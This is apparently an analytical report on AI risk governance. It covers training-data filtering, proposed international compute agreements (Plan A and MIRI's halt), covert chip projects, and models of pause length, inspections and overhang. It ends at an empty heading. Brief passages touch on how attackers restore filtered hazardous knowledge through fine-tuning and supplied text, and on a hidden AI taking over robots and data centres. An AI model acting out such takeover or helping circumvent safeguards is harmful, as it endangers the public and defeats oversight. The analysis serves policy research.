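The filtered models could still use information supplied with a question. Like the unfiltered model, they did well on questions about a scientific paper when given its abstract. An AI agent that searches the web could therefore find what its developer removed from the training text. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied text, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

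O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little danger if an attacker could find the same passage with a search engine. This is convincing for isolated facts, but less so for a model that can combine findings from many papers and correct a user's mistakes. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure those abilities.

Filtering training data lowers the risk of biological misuse without delaying general capability. A model of catastrophe risk would therefore use a lower monthly hazard for biological misuse and leave the hazard from loss of control unchanged. The size of the reduction depends on whether other developers release unfiltered open models of similar ability, which an attacker could use instead. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, which relies on the same programming knowledge that developers want their models to have.

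### Controls on biological datasets

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and their developers can leave dangerous organisms out of the training data. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes when it trained its genome model Evo 2, and the model does poorly on those viruses. But Evo 2's weights and the genomes of many of these viruses are public, so others can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The dataset needed for this is small because virus genomes are short.

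Governments or research funders could instead restrict access to the datasets. Restricting sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded would achieve little. Restricting new experimental results before publication, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread or escape immunity, could achieve more. Vaccine researchers need the same results, so a complete ban would also slow defensive work.

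O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer would train the model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. Approved scientists could then work with the material because the model can use information in its prompt, an ability that is a weakness when its weights are public.

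## Could a hidden project catch up under a worldwide limit on compute?

A government could sign an agreement to limit AI development and secretly keep some chips for a hidden project. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence because it would have so few chips. It could reach it years sooner if better methods leaked to it or if it stole a finished model.

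The threat also depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. A covert project has to catch up with legal developers if they keep advancing, but any progress it makes puts it ahead if they stop.

### Two designs for a worldwide limit

In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments agree on Plan A in 2029. They locate nearly all AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. After a short shutdown, companies start training again under a limit on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. In 2035 they pause at AI as good as the top human experts and have it work on safety. In 2040 they let development continue to superintelligence.

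Until the pause, most progress comes from adding monitored chips. The governments hold back better methods because a covert project can copy methods but not chips. This would leave developers with far more compute than before if the agreement collapsed and they began to race. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this extra compute "dry tinder", according to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research. The scenario addresses this risk by making each side able to destroy the other's new data centres.

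The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, wants a halt instead. Its governance team's paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop AI from advancing until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

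| | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limit on capabilities, rising until 2035 | No runs above $10^{24}$ operations; approval and monitoring from $10^{22}$ |
| Chips | Nearly all in monitored data centres; total keeps growing | No clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Research | Public, with bans on risky methods | No research towards superintelligence or against verification |
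| End | Pause ends in 2040 | When safety research has a record of success over years |

The upper training limit is about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. People could still use existing models. The chip limit makes the training limit harder to break. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a long training run. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations.

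Medium-sized runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for inspectors to interview. They would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

*AI 2040* projects the equivalent of 200 million H100s worldwide at the start of 2029. Governments could locate 98.5 per cent of all chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. That would leave 3 million H100-equivalents unlocated.

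A supplement to the scenario estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence (80 per cent interval). The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which the AI Futures Project says does not account for the possibility of later detection. The branch of the scenario in which China runs a covert project assumes only 500,000.

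Half a million hidden chips is a plausible figure but not a cautious one, because Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is already higher. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, which China could declare under an agreement, and they will be old by 2029. Still, the estimate shows that chips can go missing on this scale even before a government tries to hide them.

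### What a 200-fold shortage would do

About half of the world's chips in the scenario work on AI research, so the covert project has 200 times less research compute than everyone else together. In the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold. With the same parameters, a cut by a factor of $R$ slows it by a factor of $R^{0.78}$:

$$200^{0.78} \approx 60$$

If legal developers could have built superintelligence in one more year, a covert project with no outside help would need about 60 years to build it. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates of hidden chips.

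| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Shortfall | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Low end of the 80 per cent interval | 500-fold | About 125-fold |
| 500,000 | The covert-project branch | 200-fold | About 60-fold |
| 1.5 million | Median before detection | 67-fold | About 26-fold |
| 3 million | Every chip that governments fail to locate | 33-fold | About 15-fold |

The formula describes a tenfold cut in compute and may not hold for a 200-fold cut. Its uncertainty also grows with the size of the cut. The exponents that give an interval of 3.5-fold to 8-fold for a tenfold cut give 18-fold to 120-fold for a 200-fold cut, and the exponent itself might be different for a developer with half a per cent of the usual compute.

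Some of the formula's simplifications make the covert project look too fast. The 60-fold figure applies only once the project's software is about three times as efficient as the legal developers' was at the same level of capability. Until then the project is slower, starting at 200-fold, and the improvement could take years. Its chips also wear out. One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan thinks most would fail after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs more than a decade would lose most of its chips by the halfway point unless it could replace them in secret.

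Other simplifications make the covert project look too slow. No single company would have had all the world's research compute. Compared with a leading developer that had a quarter of it, the project would have one-fiftieth of the compute and be about 21 times slower. Half a million H100s is also nearly half of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so a covert project could run most of the experiments that companies run now.

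The formula is fitted to gradual progress, so it cannot rule out a radically better method that would make it irrelevant. Another reader assumes that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million brain-like AI systems at human speed, though nobody knows how to build such a system. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary widely.

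### How thin is the margin?

The scenario's covert project progresses faster than the 60-fold figure implies. According to one reader, it reaches the level of top human experts around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why it should need more than ten years for work that the leaders would have finished in about one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it, and that the result also depends on how many methods leak.

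Legal developers resume in 2040, about four years before the covert project would finish. That margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the model. A covert project that starts in 2030 and is expected to take 14 years would finish by 2040 if it progressed only 40 per cent faster than expected. Under the formula, a project with 1.5 million chips instead of 500,000 would progress more than twice as fast and finish around 2036. Leaked methods complicate this estimate, since extra chips do not make leaks arrive sooner. A larger project is also easier to detect.

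The scenario's second safeguard is detection. By 2040, governments are confident that no covert project exists because they have reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect a site without revealing its secrets. The AI Futures Project estimates about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would exist in a world like Plan A's. It thinks governments would very likely find a project of this size even without them, but is less sure of this.

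### Leaked methods and stolen models

Leaks can matter more than the number of chips. Suppose published methods make each operation $g$ times as productive every year, and the covert project adopts them all but discovers nothing itself. The time $T$, in years, that it needs to match one year of everyone else's research compute at the original efficiency is then

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + 200 \ln g)}{\ln g}$$

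| Yearly gain from leaked methods | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 200 years |
| 1.2-fold | 20 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years |
| 2-fold | 7 years |
| 3.5-fold (estimate by Whitfill and colleagues) | 4.4 years |

A covert project could therefore finish before the pause begins if public research continued at its recent pace. For the agreement to keep it more than a decade behind, usable progress would have to fall to about 1.5-fold a year. A sceptic in the same discussion expects bureaucratic delays and disputes between regulators to slow algorithmic progress by no more than half. Halving 3.5-fold growth on a logarithmic scale leaves about 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate the covert project would have the algorithmic progress it needs in less than eight years.

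Plan A makes this problem harder by requiring companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project expects publication to discourage investment in new methods, since competitors could copy them immediately. But a company would still gain something from being first, and a member of the project has reportedly accepted that limiting this investment depends mostly on regulation.

One example in the scenario comes in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, and researchers everywhere soon know about it. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents argue until both countries agree to ban it. By then a covert project would know about the idea too. Methods that depend on scale would be less of a problem because they mainly help developers with the largest training runs, so the AI Futures Project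 lists ways to encourage such methods among its open research questions.

A stolen model would be worse than a leaked method. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. A covert project that obtained the top-expert AI of 2035 could run tens of thousands of copies on 500,000 chips and use them for research. Neither the 60-fold figure nor the table covers this case, because both assume the project has to reach that level by itself.

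The scenario mostly assumes that theft will not be a problem. Governments quickly become confident that they can prevent it, and they allow training to resume in January 2030. Astral Codex Ten explains that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. The AI Futures Project says that governments without this confidence could keep training paused, but would eventually have to agree on whether theft was possible. It also wants better estimates of how much a covert project could gain through distillation.

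### When everyone else stops

MIRI's agreement would stop legal projects from advancing the frontier, so a covert project would not have to keep pace with them. With 500,000 H100s, it could perform about $6 \times 10^{27}$ operations in a year, thousands of times the limit on a legal training run. A halt therefore depends even more on finding the chips. Starting the halt early would help, because there would be fewer chips to find.

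Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, makes a related argument against a halt. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has powerful AI too. Under a halt that began in 2030, the same project might by 2040 have made its software 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

The sceptic in the AI Futures Project's discussion disagrees and would go further than MIRI by dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. A hidden project could not then replace its hardware. Even if it built a dangerous AI, there would be few robots and data centres for that AI to take over, whereas under Plan A the world would be full of both. He also puts the chance that intelligence agencies would discover a covert project at more than 70 per cent, and thinks that countries willing to destroy their own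 factories would punish it severely.

They disagree mainly about what a hidden AI could do once it existed. If it could design decisive weapons with little equipment, a world with no other advanced AI would be very vulnerable. If it needed an industrial base, it would be more dangerous under Plan A. Kokotajlo accepts that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better.

### How limits on compute wear away

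Both designs become harder to enforce over time. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines this for a regime modelled on MIRI's agreement. Barnett, who also worked on that agreement, looks for changes that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

| Development | Why the limit weakens | Possible response | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed training | Small clusters could jointly train a dangerous model | Lower limits on cluster size or memory | With difficulty |
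| Cheaper algorithms | Dangerous training fits under the threshold | Lower threshold, restrict research | Almost impossible |
| New type of AI | Training compute may stop predicting danger | Monitor how people run models | Almost impossible |
| AI that automates research | Running an existing model is enough to make progress | Monitor even small clusters | Almost impossible |

More efficient algorithms are the easiest of these to quantify. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The largest cluster outside monitoring in MIRI's agreement can perform about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a year, a fifth of the upper training limit. It could do the equivalent of the full limit after about 18 months at the 3-fold rate, or about five months at the 60-fold rate. An agreement that succeeded in stopping research would last longer,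 which is why Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Automated research weakens those limits. Inspectors can interview a few thousand specialists, but not every copy of an AI system that can do the same work. Once such a model exists, governments also have to control where it runs, which is much harder than controlling training. Deleting it would not reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. Plan A involves deliberately building such models by 2035, which creates a danger that MIRI's agreement is meant to avoid.

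New hardware could have a similar effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects analogue computing to run today's leading models on about 20 watts within a decade, which would make a limit based on current chips nearly useless. Barnett thinks a new way of making chips is unlikely to arrive soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

*The Closing Window* gives no dates or probabilities for most of these changes, so it can't show how long governments have. Barnett argues that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and recommends acting early by locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor chips. Those steps would cost much less than a halt and would also help governments that only wanted to slow AI down.

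### Would a government take the risk?

Plan A puts the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo gives about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid total catastrophe.

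The paper puts the chance that a covert project succeeds, by staying undetected and progressing fast enough, at less than 10 per cent in its scenario, and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting. This does not follow from the probability alone. Suppose a covert project had a 10 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of discovery. It would still be worthwhile on average if the government judged the benefit of success to be more than six times the harm from discovery. A government could conceivably judge this of a technology that might decide which country dominates the world, unless the penalty is severe.

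Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would also get that benefit if it signed and complied, and it could lose the benefit if its cheating were discovered, so the slowdown is more a reason to sign than to cheat.

Fear of AI may not prevent cheating either. A government that thinks advanced AI is very dangerous can negotiate a low limit and still gain an advantage by secretly going slightly above it. Fear would be a stronger deterrent if leaders expected to lose control of their own covert project, and supporters of both designs hope to convince them that they would.

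### Disputes between governments and power over citizens

A critic who debated the plan with the AI Futures Project sees its lack of a procedure for settling disputes as a serious obstacle. In the 2031 case, the two presidents can only threaten and bargain, and each can cripple the other's economy by destroying its data centres. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still be better than no agreement, and that he would welcome a better procedure. The lack of a procedure also affects the model of the covert project, because the project can use a published method for as long as the argument about it lasts.

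The same critic doubts that China would want such an intrusive deal. He puts the American lead at about eight months and points out that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. Kokotajlo agrees that China would have less reason to sign if it had caught up, but says the United States would then have more reason to sign.

Plan A would also give governments access to most uses of AI. In its final stage, up to 100 billion H100-equivalents would run with no guarantee that operators delete users' conversations, while only 100,000, about one in a million, would have a full guarantee. By then people would depend on AI to run businesses and political campaigns. The critic expects governments to drop even the promised privacy protections, because the agreement would work without them.

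Kokotajlo answered that surveillance could be worse if a few companies or one government secretly controlled the strongest AI, and that only a halt might be less threatening than Plan A in this respect. He said Plan A would still work with much more private use of computing. But the more of that computing governments leave unmonitored, the harder it is for them to tell whether someone is using it for banned research.

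MIRI's agreement requires less information about ordinary users. As long as existing models are not dangerous, inspectors only need to know whether chips are running a model or training one. The burden falls instead on researchers, who would face interviews about their work and legal bans on parts of it, possibly for decades.

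## Does a pause lower the risk, and how long can rivals keep it?

A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if researchers learn enough about safety while it lasts to outweigh the danger from AI systems already in use. Rivals can keep it only while each has time to respond if the other cheats. Gan models both conditions in a working paper from November 2026. In the main example, where nearly every number is an assumption, a pause cuts the risk sharply, but two rival countries have reason to keep it for only about 19 months.

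### How the model works

During the takeoff, capability $F$ rises from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists), at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK}$$

Here $K$ is total compute and $x$ is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The factor $\phi(F)$ is how much a model of capability $F$ speeds up research, and it rises tenfold during the takeoff.

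The monthly hazard $\lambda$ has one part for having a capable system and another for advancing to a stronger one:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The term $h(F)$ is the danger of keeping a system of capability $F$ in use, and the term with $k(F)$ is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause removes only the second danger. Safety knowledge $S$ reduces both. At the usual level of safety research, $S$ grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

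| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability with a year's pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's figure for a different policy |
| Follower's lag | 6 months | Middle of AI Futures Project's 4–8 months |
| Time to catch a halted leader | 12 months | AI Futures Project's rough estimate |
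| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Share of full-speed hazard due to advancing | 50% | Gan's assumption |

The AI Futures Project guessed that risk could fall to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan applied that figure to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and set the productivity of safety research to produce it. Because Gan built the reduction into the model, its results are not evidence that a pause would lower the risk, but they can show how the benefit depends on when the pause happens, how the freed compute is used and how a rival behaves.

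### When a month of waiting is worth it

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, derives a simple test for a short pause by a single developer. Let $m$ be the safety knowledge gained in a month, $A$ the cumulative hazard still ahead and $w$ the monthly hazard of standing still. If development afterwards follows its old course, a month of pause reduces cumulative hazard by

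$$mA - w$$

At the start of the takeoff, $A$ is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 per cent probability, and $w$ is only 0.002 because the first system is not very dangerous. With $m$ at 0.086, a month of pause reduces the hazard by about 0.117. Later the reduction is smaller, because the existing system is more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead. From about month 16 of the 18, pausing raises the risk.

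If safety research produced no knowledge, $m$ would be zero and the same pause would only prolong the exposure. Other ways of slowing down have the same problem. Limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30, which would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points if safety research were useless. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from a later system, so even whether slowing down raises or lowers the risk is a matter of judgement.

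The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk of going too fast is higher and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests this argument by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and that half of early knowledge loses its value by the end. With both changes, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the start of the takeoff to month 9. But waiting until month 9 only lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27 per cent, from 30 per cent if the pause starts immediately. With only one of the changes, the best time to start stays within about two months of the Automated Coder.

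A longer takeoff could matter more. When Gan extends the takeoff to 36 months and adds a racing follower, the best time for the leader to begin a pause alone is almost month 15.

### How long a leader can wait alone

The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = \text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

The second term is diffusion from the leader, with $\delta$ at about 0.106. In the fitted model, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. It fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

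The 81 per cent figure is inferred from the assumed lag and catch-up time, and is sensitive to both. In a simplified version of the model with the same catch-up time, the share would be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

If both countries race at full speed, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent. The table shows how different rules in the leading country would change that probability while the follower keeps racing, and how much of the probability comes from each country.

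| Rule in the leading country | Total | Leader causes it | Follower causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| 5% of compute to research, 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 25% to safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |
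| Research only with older AI models | 87% | 51% | 36% |

If nobody else is developing AI, the last two rules lower the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent. But they raise the global risk because most of the delay comes late in the takeoff. The leader spends extra months with very capable systems while the follower gets close, so two dangerous programmes run at once. The follower also learns about safety only half as fast. Limiting research to a fixed share of compute spreads the delay more evenly, though too low a share still raises the global risk. At 0.85 per cent, the leader just stays ahead, but the global risk rises from 41 to 67 per cent.

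This is a serious objection to a risk ceiling, which the AI Futures Project considers the ideal form of domestic regulation if governments can run it well. But the project would relax the ceiling if China accelerated, while the leader in Gan's model keeps to it whatever the follower does. The project also expects slower American progress to slow China, because China would have weaker models to distil and fewer methods to copy. Gan's model includes this effect in its diffusion term, and the ceiling still raises global risk in that model.

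All the figures in the table assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the other. If the follower also completes its takeoff, the probability is 99 per cent with no rule and still 94 per cent with a 12-month pause by the leader. It falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader did at full speed. A country considering pausing alone would therefore want to share its safety research with its rival.

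### Slowing the follower

A government can also gain time by restricting the follower, through chip controls or better protection of its own companies' methods. Without these measures, the leader can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, and the risk is 29 per cent.

| Restriction on the follower | Longest pause by the leader | Risk with that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
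| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Research speed cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion adds the most time here, partly because it is a larger change than the others. When catch-up time is twice the lead, as in this example, a small percentage cut in diffusion adds about as much time as the same cut in the follower's own research. A 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. The choice between chip controls and security should therefore depend on which can achieve a given cut more cheaply, but Gan does not model the costs.

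Even halving diffusion gains the leader only about three months. A mutual pause can last as long as both sides comply. In the model, a 24-month pause leaves a 7 per cent risk and a 36-month pause leaves 2.3 per cent. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If it does not, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

### Why an agreement has a clock

During a mutual pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. In Gan's model, the follower's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats after two years therefore has four times the research capacity it had when the pause began, and it catches the halted leader sooner.

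| Month of the pause in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

The catch-up time halves rather than falling to a quarter, because diffusion from the halted leader is no faster than before. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months.

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. As this time shrinks, inspectors need to find violations faster, which costs more. Gan gives each country's possible outcomes a value to calculate when the cost becomes too high:

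- 2.5 if both comply, before paying for inspections
- 3.2 for a country that cheats successfully
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other races

If the cheating country is caught in time, the other restarts and both end up racing. Compared with racing, a country gains 1.5 from complying and 2.2 from cheating successfully. Cheating is therefore unattractive only if its chance of success is below $1.5/2.2$, or 68 per cent, so inspectors need at least a 32 per cent chance of finding a violation in time.

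Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, so it will pay at most that much for inspections. Gan sets the cost so that 1.5 buys inspections that would find a violation at an average rate of 0.056 a month. At this rate they need 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance:

$$1 - e^{-0.056 \times 6.9} \approx 0.32$$

After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower would need less than 6.9 months to catch up. From then on, inspections good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. The date depends heavily on the inputs.

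| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

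If inspections cost half as much, cooperation could last until the end of the period the game covers. The planned pause is 36 months, and a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research makes compliance safer. In the simulation, it cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries are then willing to pay more for inspections and gain less by cheating.

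A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research and needs only 4.4 months to catch up from six months behind. Chip controls that keep a rival short of compute may therefore make an agreement easier to sustain. They could also make the rival less willing to sign, but the game leaves out this effect because it takes the gains from cooperation as given.

### How much to trust the 19 months

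Gan acknowledges that the values for winning, losing and cooperating are invented. They are also based on a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, while the rest of the model uses 80 per cent. When Gan uses the simulated risks instead, cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, racing is so dangerous that the leader would keep waiting even if a rival cheated, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, cooperation is barely worthwhile even on the first day, because the countries have less to gain from it.

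Being overtaken is also a lasting loss in the game. In the simulation, a follower that starts cheating on the first day overtakes the halted leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower in this model only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival.

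Inspections that are just good enough to deter cheating would not reliably prevent it. At that minimum level, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The AI Futures Project wants governments to be confident that no covert project exists, which would require much better inspections. Plan A's final pause is also supposed to last five years, far beyond any date in the table.

The mechanism is more convincing than the date. As long as compute keeps growing, the time to respond shrinks even if neither country improves its AI, so an inspection schedule that is adequate in the first year may be too slow in the third.

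### Would progress jump when the pause ends?

After a pause, progress might resume at its old rate or jump to where it would have been without the pause. If it jumps, the pause delays little and society gets several years' worth of advances at once. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, argues that a limit on training compute causes such a jump only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can make up for lost time.

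Gan's model falls between the two extremes because compute keeps growing during the pause but capability and methods do not. The table uses the equation for a pause that begins at the Automated Coder. Without a pause, the takeoff ends at month 18.

| Length of pause | End of takeoff if progress resumes at the old rate | In Gan's model | If developers catch up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 30 | Month 23 | Month 18 |
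| 24 months | Month 42 | Month 31 | Month 24 |
| 36 months | Month 54 | Month 40 | Month 36 |

A 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months. After a 36-month pause, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months takes less than four months.

The effect of a pause depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute alone. The model of Whitfill and colleagues suggests about half. Suppose that without a pause, training compute would grow fourfold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold. If developers keep buying chips during a two-year pause but run no experiments, they finish it with 16 times the compute but the old methods. Without the pause, effective compute would have grown 196-fold, so on a logarithmic scale developers recover a little over half of the lost progress with their first full-sized training runs. In the model, methods then improve faster than usual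 until they catch up too, because researchers have 16 times as much compute for experiments.

More of the lost progress would return immediately after a pause if old methods work much better in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, and less would if developers need practice at each scale. AI Impacts suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, progress depends heavily on methods and experience. It would also help to know whether a leading company could immediately make good use of a hundred times its usual compute, and what would stop it.

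AI Impacts also lists reasons to doubt that developers would catch up fully. Better models bring in revenue, investment and talented staff, and help with research themselves. A pause interrupts all of this. Investors would also probably buy fewer chips if nobody could use them to train better models, so a large unused stock might not build up. Gan's model leaves this out.

History offers little evidence either way. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that depend on one important input, as AI does on chips, and that advanced unusually fast after a pause, but found no clear case. Land speed records came closest, though it notes that the catch-up did not last and that few people worked on the technology. This is only weak evidence against a jump in progress after a pause, because few technologies have stopped for years while their main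 input kept improving. *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that there is probably no good historical comparison.

How a restriction ends is easier to control. A restriction could end suddenly if the law expires, a court strikes it down or a government panics about a foreign rival. AI Impacts therefore prefers a gradually rising limit, or safety tests for large training runs, to a fixed ceiling that later disappears. A sudden end is more dangerous under an agreement that holds back research while chips accumulate. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that if such a deal collapsed in 2033, AI could advance 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal.

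### Is a fast catch-up dangerous?

In Gan's model, a fast catch-up after a pause is surprisingly harmless. Even if safety research has no effect, a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability.

This follows from the assumption that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. Going twice as fast doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months, so the total danger from advancing stays the same, while the danger of having capable systems falls. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that if going twice as fast more than doubles the monthly danger, catching up could raise the risk instead.

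That seems plausible, because a developer that trains a much stronger model every two weeks may not have time to test one before it trains the next. AI Impacts also expects time to be most useful when the strongest models are available to study, and a fast catch-up shortens that period. Gan's model excludes the main reason to worry about overhang, so its result is a poor reason to dismiss that worry.

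### Months gained or safety work done?

One of Plan A's authors argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its success, because a well-run slowdown of five years could reduce the risk more than a badly run one of ten. On this view, three things matter more than time. Developers should build AI systems capable enough to do safety research, and use them for it. They should study the kind of AI that will later be dangerous, since a long study of AI before the Transformer would have been mostly wasted. They should also accept less efficient but safer designs, such as models that reason in text people can read, and use extra chips to make up the difference.

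Gan's results support part of this argument. In the table of domestic rules, a pause of the same length leaves a risk of 71 per cent if all the compute goes to customers and 29 per cent if the freed compute goes to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also considers a developer that does not slow down. If it moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

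Critics of the plan reply that delay accounts for most of the benefit of restricting AI. A slower pace gives governments time to make policy and workers time to adjust, even if safety research achieves little. *Plan A* partly agrees and also expects slower development to reduce job losses and the concentration of power, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One co-author wants development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Gan's model leaves these benefits out because it counts only catastrophes.

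The Plan A author who puts safety work first also gives delay considerable weight, estimating the chance of a great future at 20 per cent with no slowdown, 50 per cent with a simple ten-year slowdown without special provision for safety research, and 95 per cent with a well-run Plan A. On these figures, the simple slowdown provides 30 of the 75 percentage points gained. These are one person's judgements, and because they compare slowdowns of the same length, they are little help in deciding how many years a government should give up for better safety research.

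Gan's model includes a similar judgement, that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated compute. Researchers in the model therefore keep learning during a pause even if every chip is used to serve customers. If safety research depended entirely on compute, a pause that gave it none would achieve nothing, but the 71 per cent figure would greatly understate the value of a simple pause if the research depended mostly on people having time to think.

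## How much does the answer depend on which input is withheld?

The answer depends heavily on which input is withheld. Withholding compute from every developer delays the most capable AI by years. Withholding chips from one country sets that country back by months, and withholding model weights or outputs hardly slows the leading developer. The effect of withholding compute also depends on whether the developer loses training runs or experiments, and on what it can use instead.

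### The restrictions side by side

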